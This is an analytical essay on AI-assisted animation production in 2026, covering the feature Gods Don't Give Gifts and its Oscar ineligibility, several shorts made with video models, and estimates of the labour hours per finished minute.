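Camp lists a co-writer, voice actors, composers, editors, animators and foley artists, who record footsteps, rustling clothes and other sounds to match the picture. Cartoon Contender's *Gods Don’t Give Gifts* (2026) adds visual leads, designers and animation leads from the film's IMDb entry. A lead normally directs other people's work, so London had rebuilt part of a studio's hierarchy, with people whose job was to keep other people's shots looking alike.

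AI models did the drawing, painting and rendering. London calls them "a new form of CGI" (computer-generated imagery) and says they make possible things that would be "prohibitively expensive to do any other way". That explains why he used AI for the pictures, and probably also why he used it for little else. Creating a future Earth on film normally takes sets or a large visual-effects crew, while an actor can record a part in a short session. Replacing the actor with an AI voice would have saved little and might have made the film much worse, because Scheuermann heard little nuance in AI voices.

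Human voices and music also help to sell the film. Saatchi assures doubtful cinema owners that people made the film and its story, according to Inquisitr's *Fable Studios' AI film 'Gods Don't Give Gifts'* (2026), which summarises interviews that London and Saatchi gave to CBS News and The Hollywood Reporter.

The musician Grimes has a small part, and accounts of it differ. Inquisitr reports a brief physical appearance. Popular AI (2026), in *Grimes is starring in an AI-generated movie*, says that Grimes recorded the lines of an aristocrat named Zayinth Alda and that a model generated the face and movement. The second version fits better with London's statement that AI made every image. Popular AI asks who should get the credit for the look the aristocrat gives a dealer before walking out. In a studio, it would go to an animator working from the actor's recording. Here it could go to the model,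 or to the person who wrote the prompt and chose the clip.

### How much labour it took

Thirty-one people working 60 hours a week for 52 weeks would put in about 97,000 hours. The real figure must be lower, because few voice actors spend a year on one film, and London had only eight collaborators about halfway through the year. If only he and those eight kept up that pace, they worked about 28,000 hours. For a 90-minute film, those totals are roughly 1,070 and 310 hours per finished minute. Dupré's quotas imply about 175 hours per finished minute for the main stages of a studio's 3D television series, and the crew of *Hell Grind* worked at most about 26 hours per finished minute in their two weeks.

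These figures need to be adjusted down, whereas Higgsfield's need to be adjusted up. London has a reason to stress the long weeks because he has to persuade people that his film wasn't made by someone who, in his words, "clicked a button and out came a movie". I trust the lower total more, though it could still be too high.

A television series is also an imperfect comparison, since cinema films get far more work per minute. At 40 hours a week, London's two totals equal about 13 and 47 years of one person's work, while the small crew of *Flow* needed up to 125 years. London's team therefore probably saved a lot of labour, but much less than the two-week schedule of *Hell Grind* suggests.

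One person working 60-hour weeks would have needed between nine and 31 years to do this team's work. But the film's length alone did not force London to hire people, since Hooroo Jackson made the 88-minute *DreadClub* alone in six months. Critics complained that *DreadClub* had stiff characters, an inconsistent style and a plot that was hard to follow. London filled jobs that address these problems. Animation and visual leads are there to catch the first two, and a co-writer or an editor might have noticed the third.

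Reviewing the clips would also have been a problem for one person. If *Gods Don't Give Gifts* took as many attempts as *Hell Grind* seems to have taken, about 61,000, one person spending five minutes on each would need more than a year and a half of 60-hour weeks to review them. An anthology makes that work easy to share, because one group can finish a story while another is still designing the next. London had to give up some control to share the work, as Zilbalodis did when he hired a crew after *Away*.

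### Fable and Showrunner

The producer, Fable Studio, is an AI start-up that Saatchi runs. It is also behind an attempt to use AI to restore *The Magnificent Ambersons*, Orson Welles's 1942 film. Its best-known product, Showrunner, is meant to let viewers generate whole episodes of a show from prompts, an idea close to the one-person claim. Fable demonstrated the idea in 2023 with unauthorised episodes of *South Park*, whose characters are flat cut-outs that barely move. That made the animation far easier than anything in London's film.

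When Fable wanted people to buy cinema tickets, it backed a director with a following and a team of about 31. This doesn't prove that Showrunner fails at its purpose. Someone who asks for an episode about their own friends may enjoy a clumsy one because part of the fun is having made it, but strangers who buy cinema tickets don't have that reason to overlook a film's flaws.

Showrunner could still succeed as a simpler product, whereas *Gods Don't Give Gifts* is meant to compete with studio films in cinemas. Fable's choice is fairly good evidence that, in 2026, even a company with strong reasons to believe in automatically generated episodes did not expect a prompt to produce a feature film.

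### The Academy's ruling

Fable planned to enter the film for the Oscar for best animated feature, with billboards and advance screenings for members of the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences. In November 2026 the Academy ruled it ineligible. On 23 November the Academy announced a record 38 eligible films (Cartoon Contender, *2027 Oscars*, 2026), and *Gods Don't Give Gifts* was not among them (Martins, *O primeiro filme feito com IA não participará do Oscar*, 2026).

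The decision depended on the Academy's definition of animation, which had changed since 2024. The Academy's *Special Rules for the Animated Feature Film Award* (2024) required a "frame-by-frame technique" for movement and performances, and did not count motion capture or real-time puppetry by themselves as animation techniques. Using a video model would have been hard to reconcile with that wording, because the model works on all the frames of a clip together. Under the rules for the current awards, as Cartoon Contender quotes them, an animated film instead gives characters or objects the illusion of life "by having movement created for them, by any human means".

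So the Academy now cares less about the technique and more about who creates the movement. A 3D animator sets the poses, but if a person writes a prompt and a model generates the way a character lifts an arm, it is much harder to say that a person created the movement. The makers of *Twins Hinahima* would have a stronger case under this definition, because people animated the characters before a model repainted them.

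The definition doesn't depend on crew size. Zilbalodis would meet it with *Away*, which he animated alone, while a crew of 300 people who only wrote prompts might not.

Nick Spake, who writes Cartoon Contender, set out the best case for Fable in October, before the ruling, though he didn't expect the film to be nominated. The category's rules didn't mention AI, and the film credits people as designers and animation leads, whose work might count as human means. Spake also noted that Pixar had used a machine-learning method, neural style transfer, on the fire characters in *Elemental*, so a ban on every film that uses AI would catch films nobody objects to. He thought the definition was too vague and wanted the Academy to draw a line, as it had for live action by requiring that at least 75% of an animated feature's running time include animation of its main subjects.

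Saatchi's own argument was weaker. He told The Hollywood Reporter that the film felt more natural as animation and that the first task was to make cinemas comfortable with it. "So we're calling it animation," he said. This is a sensible way to sell an unfamiliar kind of film, but it gives the Academy no reason to think people created the movement.

The Academy's general rule on AI is more relaxed. AI tools "neither help nor harm the chances of achieving a nomination," and the Academy asks voters to consider how far a human was at the heart of the creative authorship. That rule concerns the quality of an achievement, whereas the ruling on London's film concerned its eligibility for one category. The Academy's *Awards Rules and Campaign Promotional Regulations Approved for 99th Oscars* (2026) is stricter about some awards, limiting acting awards to roles that humans demonstrably performed,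 with their consent, and writing awards to screenplays written by people. London's script, reportedly written by people, might therefore qualify for a writing award, where the film's images aren't judged.

Reports conflict on what Fable would do next. *An Ai-generated movie has been excluded from the Oscar race* (El Khyat, 2026) reported on 26 November that the producer intended to appeal. A day later, *La primera película hecha con IA generativa se queda sin Oscar* (Qué!, 2026) reported that Fable was already preparing an appeal. But Camp quotes Saatchi as saying "we respect their decisions" and adding that the debate over where AI fits will go on long after this film.

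The Academy has reversed an eligibility decision before. It first rejected Richard Linklater's *Apollo 10½* (2022) because the film-makers had shot some scenes with actors and then animated over the footage. They replied that the method covered less than a fifth of the film and supplied only the characters' outlines, and the Academy accepted the film. Fable can't make the same argument, since a model generated every image in London's film. It would have to persuade the Academy that directing a model is a human means of creating movement, and accepting that argument would open the category to nearly everyone who makes films this way.

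### The first showings

CBS News' *First-ever fully AI movie hits theaters* calls the opening the first major theatrical release of a fully AI feature, but so far the film has only a one-week run in Los Angeles, ending on 10 December, to qualify for awards. The wide release is due on 22 January 2027, and some large cinema chains have reportedly agreed to show it. It was the first AI film to get a rating from the Motion Picture Association, an R, so children under 17 need an adult with them.

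When Camp collected audience comments from Rotten Tomatoes on 6 December, there were no critics' reviews. One person found the film boring, with bad visuals and a poor script. Another thought it bold and moving and praised the voice actors. A third liked the look but felt sleepy because the story was so weak. Camp warns that nobody can tell whether these people saw the film, and three comments would mean little anyway. Still, both of the unhappy commenters complained about the writing, a job London had kept for people.

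Nobody appears to have reported the film's box-office takings yet, and a week in one city would be a poor guide to them. Saatchi compares its prospects to *Iron Lung*, a hit that the YouTuber Mark Fischbach, known as Markiplier, distributed himself. Cheng (2026), in *AI Film 'Gods Don't Give Gifts' Hopes to Tap YouTube Following*, names Fischbach, Curry Barker and Kane Parsons as creators who turned online followings into success in cinemas. Cheng thinks the AI label could be a risk, because many critics call such work slop and younger viewers strongly resist the idea of AI-generated films.

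London doesn't hide the AI label, though he complains that any mention of AI "sucks all the air out of the room". If the January release does well, it will be hard to tell how much of the demand comes from the film rather than from the following he built with his shorts. A beginner with the same models and the same 31 people would start without that following.

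## Don Quixote and Dear Upstairs Neighbors, trained animators working with AI

The animation leads on *Gods Don't Give Gifts* could reject a clip and ask for another. An animator in an ordinary studio has much finer control, and can hold a blink for two more frames without changing anything else in the shot. People used to that control can best judge how much of it remains when a model makes the pictures. In 2026, two teams in Madrid tried the same AI platform on versions of *Don Quixote*. One finished a film with 120 AI-generated shots, and the other kept two of the shots it generated.

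### La triste figura

Guillermo Miranda and Javier de la Chica made the 120-shot film *La triste figura* ("The Sorrowful Figure"). They run Contanimation, a studio founded in 2024, and like Hugo Blendl they were animators before they used AI. The film lasts 11 minutes and adapts the episode in which Don Quixote charges at windmills he takes for giants. The Spanish AI platform Magnific produced it with them, according to *Don Quijote cabalga de nuevo a lomos de la inteligencia artificial* (González, 2026).

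*Magnific Originals debuta en la animación generativa con IA* (Galán, 2026) gives the fullest account of the production. Ten people worked on the film, three from the studio and seven collaborators, between 1 July and 20 September. Galán calls this four months, but the dates span just under twelve weeks, the period given in Reason Why's *Este corto sobre Don Quijote se ha creado con Magnific* (2026).

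They divided the work much as a small studio would. Víctor Ponce drew the storyboard by hand, and the team used model sheets to settle the characters' clothes, proportions and expressions. They then wrote prompts, mostly in Spanish, and generated most of the video with Seedance 2.5. They also used an image model, Seedream 5 Pro, to help with the character designs. Carlos Bonito's soundtrack combined ordinary composition with AI production, and two dubbing actors played Don Quixote and Sancho Panza. According to Contanimation's website, the two directors choose every take and every cut.

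The team needed about 1,200 generations to get the 120 shots, or ten attempts for each. Kleverov reports five to ten for *Critterz*, where artists also draw the designs first, while the opening of *Hell Grind* took 64. Drawing the storyboard and characters beforehand probably avoided many failed clips, though the *Hell Grind* crew may also have been pickier.

Reviewing 1,200 clips at five minutes each would take 100 hours. If the two directors worked 40-hour weeks throughout, they put in about 960 hours, or 87 per finished minute. So either each clip took far longer than five minutes, or they spent most of their time on other things. One possibility is the edit, which Contanimation says "takes longer than anyone expects". If all ten people had worked full time, the total would have been about 435 hours per finished minute, well above Dupré's 175 for a studio's 3D series, but the composer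 and two voice actors are unlikely to have worked full time.

The team constantly had trouble with continuity. Capes appeared on the wrong side, swords appeared in pairs, and the windmills' sails bent as they turned, so the team discarded hundreds of takes. A 3D animator never has to look for these faults because they work with one fixed puppet. The team also tried synthetic voices but rejected them because they handled the drama badly and had difficulty with Cervantes's vocabulary.

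According to Reason Why, the film's main storytelling decision was to show the giants exactly as Don Quixote experiences them. The comedy comes from the gap between his adventure and what is really happening. The choice may also have made some shots easier, because viewers know how a windmill should turn but have no firm expectations about a giant.

In an interview for Creative Bloq's *The Bionic Awards shifted my view on AI filmmaking*, Miranda had already said that people in 3D animation plan a production down to the last detail. He said AI tools require a flexibility that this training does not teach. When the model can't carry out their first idea, he and de la Chica sometimes change the plan and look for another solution that suits the story. Zilbalodis also changed his plans to save work, but he knew in advance what he could animate, whereas Miranda often has to generate a shot to find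 out whether the model can produce it.

In *Two animators reveal the roles, risks and limits of making Don Quixote* (Dean, 2026), the pair discussed the unease that AI creates. Their studio's manifesto reflects some of it, calling this a new era for cinema and adding, "Whether it’s a good one is still up to us." The manifesto also predicts that the specialist will become a generalist and the technician a director, which is more attractive to two people who already direct than to specialists who enjoy their specialism. Contanimation promises to credit all collaborators by name, which Higgsfield did not do on IMDbPro for *Hell Grind*.

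### El Forastero

De la Chica made his earlier short, *El Forastero* ("The Stranger"), without a plan. Runway, whose tools he used, published *Behind the Scenes of “El Forastero” with Director Javier De La Chica* as a customer story that ends with an invitation to talk to its sales team. The story mentions no failures, but that is weak evidence that there were none.

He began by testing a new Runway model, Gen-4.5, on pictures from his own library. He imagined an alien pointing at something that a camera movement would reveal, and decided it should be a cow. From a picture of the alien, the model generated what he calls a practically perfect brown cow. He then used Nano Banana, an image model available inside Runway, to make stills of both characters from the angles he wanted, and animated those. He started without a complete story, and compares the process to improvising music, which he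 and Miranda did together at university.

This method let him control the framing and choose which unplanned results to keep. He had much less control over how the alien moved, but that mattered little because he hadn't planned its movements beforehand. The film also has no dialogue, and its visual style suits the tools. De la Chica draws exaggerated, grotesque characters and gives them realistic textures and lighting, which helps him avoid the eerie near-human look of some AI faces.

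Improvisation works for a teaser, but an 11-minute adaptation of a famous scene needs two characters who stay consistent and a plot that ends where viewers expect. De la Chica told Runway that he wanted his next work to be longer and more controlled, and to involve small teams of storyboard artists, concept artists and 3D artists. He did some of this with *La triste figura*, bringing in more people as he sought more control.

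His work with Miranda also gives an idea of how quickly the tools improved. They have entered Runway's Gen:48 contest four times, with 48 hours to make a short each time. Their first entry was a visual joke in the style of a music video. A later one, *Ausencia*, has a full dialogue scene and won Best Animation at the Bionic Awards, an AI film competition sponsored by Adobe. A Creative Bloq journalist who arrived at the awards sceptical thought *Ausencia* stood out for its restraint, pacing and framing, which she put down to the makers' experience. She also praised what people from other creative fields could do. Floriane Bont, an advertising art director with no specific film-making skills, entered a short set in South Korea and constantly checked that its images didn't reflect a Western idea of the country. For a short of this kind, experience in judging images may matter more than training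 in animation.

### Dear Upstairs Neighbors, step by step

Google DeepMind's *Dear Upstairs Neighbors* gave its makers much more control over movement, because animators still created most of it. The short follows Ada, a young woman kept awake by her neighbours, as she imagines increasingly ridiculous causes for their noise. Its director, Connie He, worked on *Inside Out 2* at Pixar, and its supervising animator, Cassidy Curtis, spent almost two decades at DreamWorks, according to the Sundance Institute, which previewed the film in its Story Forum. After the Tribeca Festival, No Film School's *Exploring the Hybrid AI and Animation Workflow Behind This Standout Short* described it as one of the few AI projects to stand out.

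Google's own account, *How animators and AI researchers made ‘Dear Upstairs Neighbors’*, describes the process. He drew the storyboards, and the production designer Yingzong Xin designed Ada and painted the concept art. Ada's bedroom is in cool, calm colours. Her hallucinations are rough and neon, and in the most intense moments an abstract expressionist style takes over the whole picture. Google says this would be extremely difficult to achieve with traditional animation, which is a good reason to try a model. An artist can paint one frame like that, but a few minutes of film would need thousands.

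The researchers next built tools that let the artists fine-tune Google's video model Veo and image model Imagen on their own artwork, so that the models could reproduce the designs. A few example images were enough for each new style. Ada's hair, for example, has a large puff at the front and a messy bun, and both must always show in her outline without covering her face. No solid 3D sculpture of the hair can look right from every angle, because the rule only makes sense in a flat drawing. The fine-tuned Veo picked up the rule, shifting the shapes smoothly as her head turned and keeping the outline correct.

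Getting Ada to act was harder. From a text prompt, the fine-tuned model produced a character who looked like Ada but moved in random and often bizarre ways. The film needed a particular rhythm in her sleepy fingers as she typed, particular comic timing in her face and exact framing when the camera revealed something. A prompt such as "she types sleepily" doesn't specify which finger slips first, how long she pauses or when her eyelids drop, so the model fills in those details differently with each generation.

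A longer prompt narrows what the model might produce, and the *Hell Grind* crew wrote prompts of up to 3,000 words. But film usually runs at 24 frames a second, and a joke can fail because a reaction comes a few frames late. Describing every pose that precisely in words would take longer than drawing it. A better model would follow the prompt more closely, but the problem would remain because much of the imprecision is in the words.

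The team used video-to-video generation from the animators' own rough clips. Ben Knight made rough 3D animation of one scene in Maya, a standard animation program, and the researcher Andy Coenen used fine-tuned Veo models to turn it into the final image. Mattias Breitholtz preferred to draw, so he made rough 2D animation in TVPaint, and another researcher, Forrester Cole, transformed it frame by frame with Imagen. The animators could keep their usual software and adjust how much the model improvised on the rough version.

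For a hallucination of a howling dog, the team instead animated one of Xin's paintings directly with Veo. The first result looked too much like a photograph, so they switched to the fine-tuned version and then used video-to-video to try different designs for the dog and the paint around it.

Every final shot went through several rounds of criticism in daily reviews, as it would in a studio. The researchers built tools for changing only part of the picture, so that fixing one bad detail didn't mean generating the whole clip again. In one of Curtis's shots, Ada's hair needed a better outline. The researcher Erika Lu drew a rough mask over the area, and Veo added a tuft that matched the rest of the shot. Finally, the team used Veo to enlarge the film to cinema resolution.

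*Twins Hinahima* used the same basic method, with people animating and a model repainting, and its hair and in-between frames jittered. The paint texture also changes in part of *Dear Upstairs Neighbors*, but the team wanted this because the staccato rhythm makes the action more intense. An abstract style can accommodate accidents that would be errors in clean anime drawing.

According to a copy of Google DeepMind's announcement posted by forum user veee, 45 people worked on *Dear Upstairs Neighbors*, including former Pixar staff, researchers and engineers. That is more than the 31 or so credited on *Gods Don't Give Gifts*, a full-length feature. Google names the staff behind four shots of Ada. In each, an animator made the movement and at least one researcher helped turn it into the finished picture. Many of the 45 were inventing tools, so people who use those tools later won't need as many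 researchers, but they would still need animators.

The Sundance Institute's claim that the team kept "total creative control" is stronger than Google's own account, which describes models that surprised the artists and produced bloopers. The animators did control the performances, but they had to animate them to do so. In this kind of production, AI mainly replaces the work that follows rough animation, such as clean-up, colouring and rendering.

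### Flicker

The team behind Amazon's short *Flicker*, written and directed by Cris Fudge, found that having the artwork and a fine-tuned model is not always enough. Amazon says the team painted the key art by hand and built 3D characters, props and settings. They planned to fine-tune models on the art, use the 3D material to steer them, and create the visuals very quickly.

Instead, Fudge said, there was "always random drift in the AI output". The team spent more time cleaning up the model's mistakes by hand and less on the story as its deadlines approached. Seungbae Bang, a scientist at the company who had moved to another project, helped in his own time. He found a way to match the positions of a character's 3D controls, or rig, to the model's output. This let the animators control the poses more precisely, and the drift fell significantly, though Fudge doesn't say it disappeared.

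Fudge concludes that only a seasoned animator can judge the quality of AI movement and only a skilled character artist can keep a character consistent. This conclusion suits Amazon, which is building a service to connect AI tools to the software animators already use and so wants animators to believe that AI makes their expertise matter more. The reported failures are easier to believe than the praise, because a company selling AI tools gains little by admitting that its own staff had to repair the results by hand.

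### Film-makers who had to use AI

The teams on *Flicker* and *Dear Upstairs Neighbors* could get help from scientists, but most animators can't. The Next Lab Generation workshop in Madrid was closer to the situation of most animators. Its organisers chose six projects from more than 70 submissions and gave the teams eight weeks to develop material for a pitch. Every team had to use Magnific and Quill, Meta's program for drawing and animating in virtual reality, and report how many hours it spent with each tool.

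Almost every team praised Quill, though some complained that it was hard to learn. According to Cartoon Brew's *Next Lab Generation Required Filmmakers To Use Quill And Magnific*, most teams found Magnific useful for early ideas, lighting tests and mood, and good at making a single photorealistic image. But they dropped it as a production tool because it was inconsistent, they couldn't control it well enough, its images lacked personality, and its credits cost too much when a shot needed many attempts.

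The other Don Quixote, *Don Quiosker-Man*, was one of these six projects. It is about an ageing kiosk owner whose grief and money troubles lead him to believe he is a superhero. The team began with a much more ambitious AI workflow but kept two AI-rendered shots. The team behind *Rewind*, a preschool series about incompetent alien scientists, had the usual trouble keeping images consistent across a sequence. *The Message* is a short about grief for an estranged father. Daniela Belmonte Valencia's team decided that AI couldn't give it the intimate, handmade feeling it needed, so they made almost all of their sample in Quill.

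Two teams used AI more narrowly. Juan Luis Hernández used it mainly to finish the lighting and atmosphere of his fantasy *Taras*. The makers of *The Shower Club*, a comedy about older women and the changing rooms of a swimming pool, used it to develop and texture backgrounds but concluded that only hand-drawn characters would suit the film.

Ángel Arce was the exception. For *Sad Mahan*, a video-game introduction about tourism and housing in the Canary Islands, he moved his characters in Quill like marionettes and had AI help with the rendering. The result looks like paper cutouts, so these tools can be used well without a photorealistic style. He still insisted that "you have to be in control every time". The jury gave awards to *Sad Mahan*, *Taras* and *The Message*, which used AI to very different degrees.

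Eight weeks is a short time to learn two new programs while developing a film, so some teams might have done better with more practice. Money probably explains part of the gap with *La triste figura*. The invideo pair paid at most about $5.80 a clip, and at that rate Contanimation's 1,200 generations would have cost about $7,000. Magnific co-produced that film, so the directors may not have had to count credits. The workshop teams did, and ten attempts per shot must be harder to justify when each one costs money.

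### What they gained and what they gave up

Miranda and de la Chica made films they otherwise couldn't have afforded. Miranda told Creative Bloq that their own projects used to need too much time, staff and money, and that AI lets them work faster and take more risks. De la Chica had years of unused ideas. For them, a film with an occasional faulty sword was clearly better than no film. The Next Lab teams, by contrast, had Quill and their own drawing skills, and could see that an AI shot was worse than one they could make themselves.

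The reports of gains also come largely from people working with companies that sell these tools, whereas the workshop teams could say publicly that they had dropped Magnific. But anyone can watch *La triste figura*, so the evidence for a gain doesn't come only from its directors. And *Dear Upstairs Neighbors* has animated paintings that would have been very hard to make by hand.

Better models should reduce the complaints about consistency and cost. Control is harder to improve, because Google's animators got it by making rough animations of the shots themselves. This protects their part of the job but limits how much labour the model can save.

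Miguel Medrano Malo, one of the directors of *The Shower Club*, felt that the artists were left with "the boring part", getting drawings ready for the model, while the model had "the fun part", making the pictures, Cartoon Brew reports. Better models could make this problem worse. De la Chica, by contrast, finds it deeply satisfying to search through generated pictures until he recognises his own style in one. Animators won't necessarily welcome AI for removing drudgery, because some of them enjoy the work it removes.

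Arce's method looks the most promising of these for one person working alone, because he could control the movement without drawing every frame or employing a team of researchers. But he had to perform the puppets' movements himself, and the method has only been shown to work on a short game introduction.

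## Which work AI took over, which stayed with people, and how many hours remain

Ángel Arce moved his puppets himself because he wanted to decide how they moved, and such decisions take time. The makers of the AI productions did very different amounts of this work themselves. They spent from about 3 to several hundred hours per finished minute, so crew size is a poor guide to how much labour AI saved.

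### The productions side by side

The table assumes a 40-hour week and a 160-hour month. Unless a note says otherwise, it counts everyone on a crew as working full time on that production alone. This overstates the labour of crews with part-time actors and composers, and understates the labour of people who worked evenings and weekends. The last three productions used no generative AI.

| Production | Running time | People | Time taken | Hours per finished minute | Source of the figures |
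|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Zero to Hero* | 80 seconds an episode | 1 | 4 hours | 3 | Blendl, sponsored by Higgsfield |
| Valics's fairy tale | 5 minutes | 1 | 16 hours | 3 | Valics |
| invideo's episode | 3 minutes | 2 | 2 days | 11 | invideo, which sells the tool |
| *DreadClub* | 88 minutes | 1 | 6 months | 11 | Jackson |
| *Hell Grind* | 95 minutes | 15 | 2 weeks | 13 to 18 | Higgsfield, via Screen Daily |
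| *Astro Burn* | 10 minutes | 1, plus helpers | 10 weeks | 40 | Nura Studios, which sells the tool |
| *Legenda Bertuah* | 30 minutes an episode | about 10 | 1 month | 13 to 53 | TRANS7 |
| *Kök Börü* | 15 minutes | 12 | 2 weeks | 64 to 90 | Higgsfield |
| *Cat Biggie* | 60 minutes | 6 | 5 months | 80 | CJ ENM |
| *La triste figura* | 11 minutes | 10 | 12 weeks | 87 to 435 | Contanimation |
| *Gods Don't Give Gifts* | about 90 minutes | about 31 | 1 year | 310 to 1,070 | London |
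| *Voices of a Distant Star* (2002) | 25 minutes | 1 | 7 months | 45 | Shinkai |
| Dupré's 3D series | 12 minutes an episode | 53 | 1 week | 175 | Dupré's budget |
| *The Saga of Rex* | 60 minutes | 1, plus an in-betweener | 6 full-time years | 190 | Gagné's estimate |

For *Hell Grind* and *Kök Börü*, the lower figure assumes that the crew worked ten eight-hour days, and the higher figure assumes that they worked all fourteen days of the fortnight. Twelve-hour days would bring *Hell Grind* to 26. For *Legenda Bertuah*, the lower figure assumes that ten people finished an episode every week. Ozarab Media's *Indonesia Launches First Fully AI-Animated TV Show* also reports about ten people for each episode, but does not specify whether they work on several at once.

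For *La triste figura*, the lower figure counts only the two directors. For *Gods Don't Give Gifts*, both figures use the 60-hour weeks that London describes and a guessed running time of 90 minutes. The lower figure counts nine people, and the higher figure counts all 31, which gives an upper limit of about 97,000 hours. The *Astro Burn* row counts only its writer-director, and the *Saga of Rex* row counts only Gagné. Dupré's row covers the stages from storyboard to compositing.

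Surprisingly, Makoto Shinkai's 2002 film took fewer hours per minute in this table than the AI productions *Kök Börü*, *Cat Biggie* and *La triste figura*. He probably worked far more than 40 hours a week, but even at 80 hours his film would only have taken about as many hours per minute as theirs. Some AI productions therefore saved no time compared with one gifted person who chose a film he could make alone. Their makers may have been less skilled than Shinkai, or may have wanted movement that he avoided.

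### Why the figures differ so much

Some of the spread comes from what the makers counted. Higgsfield's count for *Hell Grind* leaves out the several years the film-makers had already spent on the idea and script. If two writers had each worked on it full-time for one year, that would add 3,840 hours, or 40 per finished minute, and raise the low estimate from 13 to 53. Blendl may also have left out his scripts and character designs.

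The makers' motives also matter, though less than one might expect. Most of the low figures come from people who sell AI tools or take money from those who do. But *Cat Biggie* was also an advertisement for an AI system, and its figure is 80.

The number of rejected clips explains little of the difference in hours between films. The *Hell Grind* crew made 64 attempts for each shot in the opening and the makers of *La triste figura* made ten, yet the Spanish film took at least five times as many hours of work per finished minute. Its makers drew the storyboard, settled the designs on paper, directed two actors and spent a long time on the edit. These jobs take about as long however fast a model produces clips.

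Higgsfield's two films are the cleanest comparison, because the company made both with its own platform on the same schedule. *Kök Börü* took five times as much labour per minute as *Hell Grind*, partly because its crew did more drawing and acting. *Higgsfield Debuts ‘Kök Börü’ Showcasing Hybrid Human-AI Animation Pipeline* lists twelve people, four of whom worked on sound. A studio needs few sound staff relative to its animators, so when models draw most of the pictures, sound makes up a larger share of the remaining human work.

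Length also matters, since CJ ENM could spread its preparation over 60 minutes of animation, while Contanimation had only 11. A series should therefore need less preparation per minute than a short, provided that the characters stay the same.

### What models do and what people do

Models have largely taken over the work of turning a planned shot into a finished picture. In the fully generated productions, nobody draws in-betweens, cleans up lines, colours drawings, or sets up lighting and rendering, and models make most of the backgrounds. Compositing has mostly disappeared as a separate job because a video model produces the character and the setting together. In Dupré's plan, 48 of the 53 people who deliver an episode each week work in layout, animation and compositing, and models now do at least part of their work.

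People still work on the other stages, but AI makes them faster. Language models draft scripts and shot lists, image models generate possible designs, and synthetic voices give editors dialogue to cut to. Some studios also speed up animation while keeping control of the poses. Animaj's *Behind Ozzy Fox* describes how the children's media company made a preschool series with its own tool. Artists draw the animatic, directors approve it, and animators set the key poses. The tool then helps create the poses in between, producing a rough 3D version of the scene that animators can check before lighting.

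Higgsfield generated all the voices for *Arena Zero* with AI, while London, Contanimation and the *Kök Börü* team hired actors, who cost little compared with animators.

People have kept responsibility for story, acting, timing, continuity and the choice of clips on almost every production that reports its methods. Higgsfield has good reason to advertise automation, but its head of communications, Dinara Mamleyeva, told Screen Daily that the writing of *Hell Grind* was fundamentally human-driven, and that audiences would eventually decide whether they preferred scripts by people or by AI.

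### Whether the part left to people is shrinking

Human work on continuity is shrinking fastest. In 2024, critics of *DreadClub* saw the drawing style change from cut to cut, but in 2026 even hostile critics of *Hell Grind* agreed that its characters stayed recognisable. People still had to reject some clips. In the summer of 2026, the team on *La triste figura* was throwing out takes with doubled swords, even though it was using one of the best models available. A better model would remove this fault entirely, along with the need to check for it.

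Judging movement is a harder case because it has no right answer for a model to learn. For *AnimationDiff*, Sidenmark, Fitzmaurice and colleagues (2026) interviewed five 3D animators with two to 22 years of experience. All five put appeal, believable movement and clear emotion ahead of technical faults such as sliding feet, which somebody can fix later. They judged these qualities by eye ("It is all in the gut," one said), from the camera position of the finished shot.

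The animators rarely compared several versions of a movement, because making even one took so long that they settled on an idea at the storyboard stage. Generative models make versions quickly, so choosing between them is a new job. Sidenmark and colleagues, most of whom work at Autodesk, the maker of the animation program Maya, built a tool for comparing versions. It overlays animations or sets them side by side, and can draw the whole path of a hand through a scene.

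Twelve people who knew 3D character animation then used the tool on four sets of nine generated movements, such as waving or jumping over obstacles. When asked which character reached highest or furthest, they took 47 to 83 seconds on average and were usually right, since the drawn paths showed them the answer. Choosing the most natural movement took 122 to 219 seconds because they had to watch the clips. Nine 20-second clips take three minutes to play one after another, and participants took about that long with the longer clips. The tool could therefore save them little time on this task except by playing several clips at once.

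These times are still short, at 14 to 24 seconds per clip. At that rate, a creator could look through 1,200 clips in five to eight hours, compared with 100 hours at five minutes each. Real work will be slower, because the participants were judging a plain robot figure and did not have to match its movement to the adjacent shots. Even so, the gap is large enough that a creator would probably spend most of the five minutes working out why a clip failed and rewriting the prompt. That work should shrink a lot as models follow instructions better.

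AI's role in story work is harder to assess. *AnimAgents* reports interviews with twelve animation professionals in Taiwan, all of whom already used generative AI. Several used it to cover skills they lacked. "Since I'm not good at storyboard, I generate it with AI," one said. But nine of the twelve found it hard to develop an abstract idea into a coherent story, and participants who turned to language models often got many mediocre suggestions that took a long time to filter.

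The researchers then built a system for planning an animation and gave it to four professionals for a week. One, a director at a commercial studio with 145 employees, was making a one-minute laptop advertisement. He could deliver several storyboards in a day instead of a week. The other director, who worked on an original series at a studio of 23 people, was much less satisfied. The system's outlines didn't supply a plausible event that would make a character turn to the dark side, and she found the pictures rarely met the standard an original project needs. She thought AI was at best "a bonus reference" for an unusual style.

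One director's week is weak evidence, and the system ran on GPT-4.1-mini, a small language model from 2025 that today's best models far surpass. A current model would probably write a better outline. Still, the two directors' experiences show that the same tool can remove most of the work on an advertisement, which needs a clear storyboard that the client will approve, but little of the work on a series, which needs reasons for what its characters do over many episodes.

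Better models may not reduce the hours, either, because makers can use the gain to make a better film. Three months after *Hell Grind*, Higgsfield released *The Cully Hill Boys*, a 110-minute action comedy with the licensed likenesses of celebrities. It imitates live action, so it is only indirect evidence about animation. Semafor's *AI startup produces fully AI-generated feature-length film* (2026) reports that it took four weeks and cost $2 million, half of it for AI processing. Although the company had newer tools and more practice than it did for *Hell Grind*, production took twice as long, and computing cost about $9,100 per finished minute, up from $4,200.

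A person can also choose to keep a task that a model could do. Spencer spent nine months on two minutes of film because he wanted it to remain his own at every stage. Better models won't shorten that kind of work unless what he enjoys changes.

### How small a team can get

Suppose a share h of a studio's labour has to stay with people, and AI makes the rest a times faster. The labour left, as a fraction of the original, is

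h + (1 − h)/a

This is Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to calculate how much faster a program can run when only part of it speeds up. However large a becomes, the total never falls below h. The table applies the formula to a team of 200 that must deliver the same product on the same schedule.

| Share that stays with people (h) | Rest 10 times faster | Rest 100 times faster | Rest takes no time |
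|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 56 people | 42 people | 40 people |
| 5% | 29 people | 12 people | 10 people |
| 0.5% | 21 people | 3 people | 1 person |

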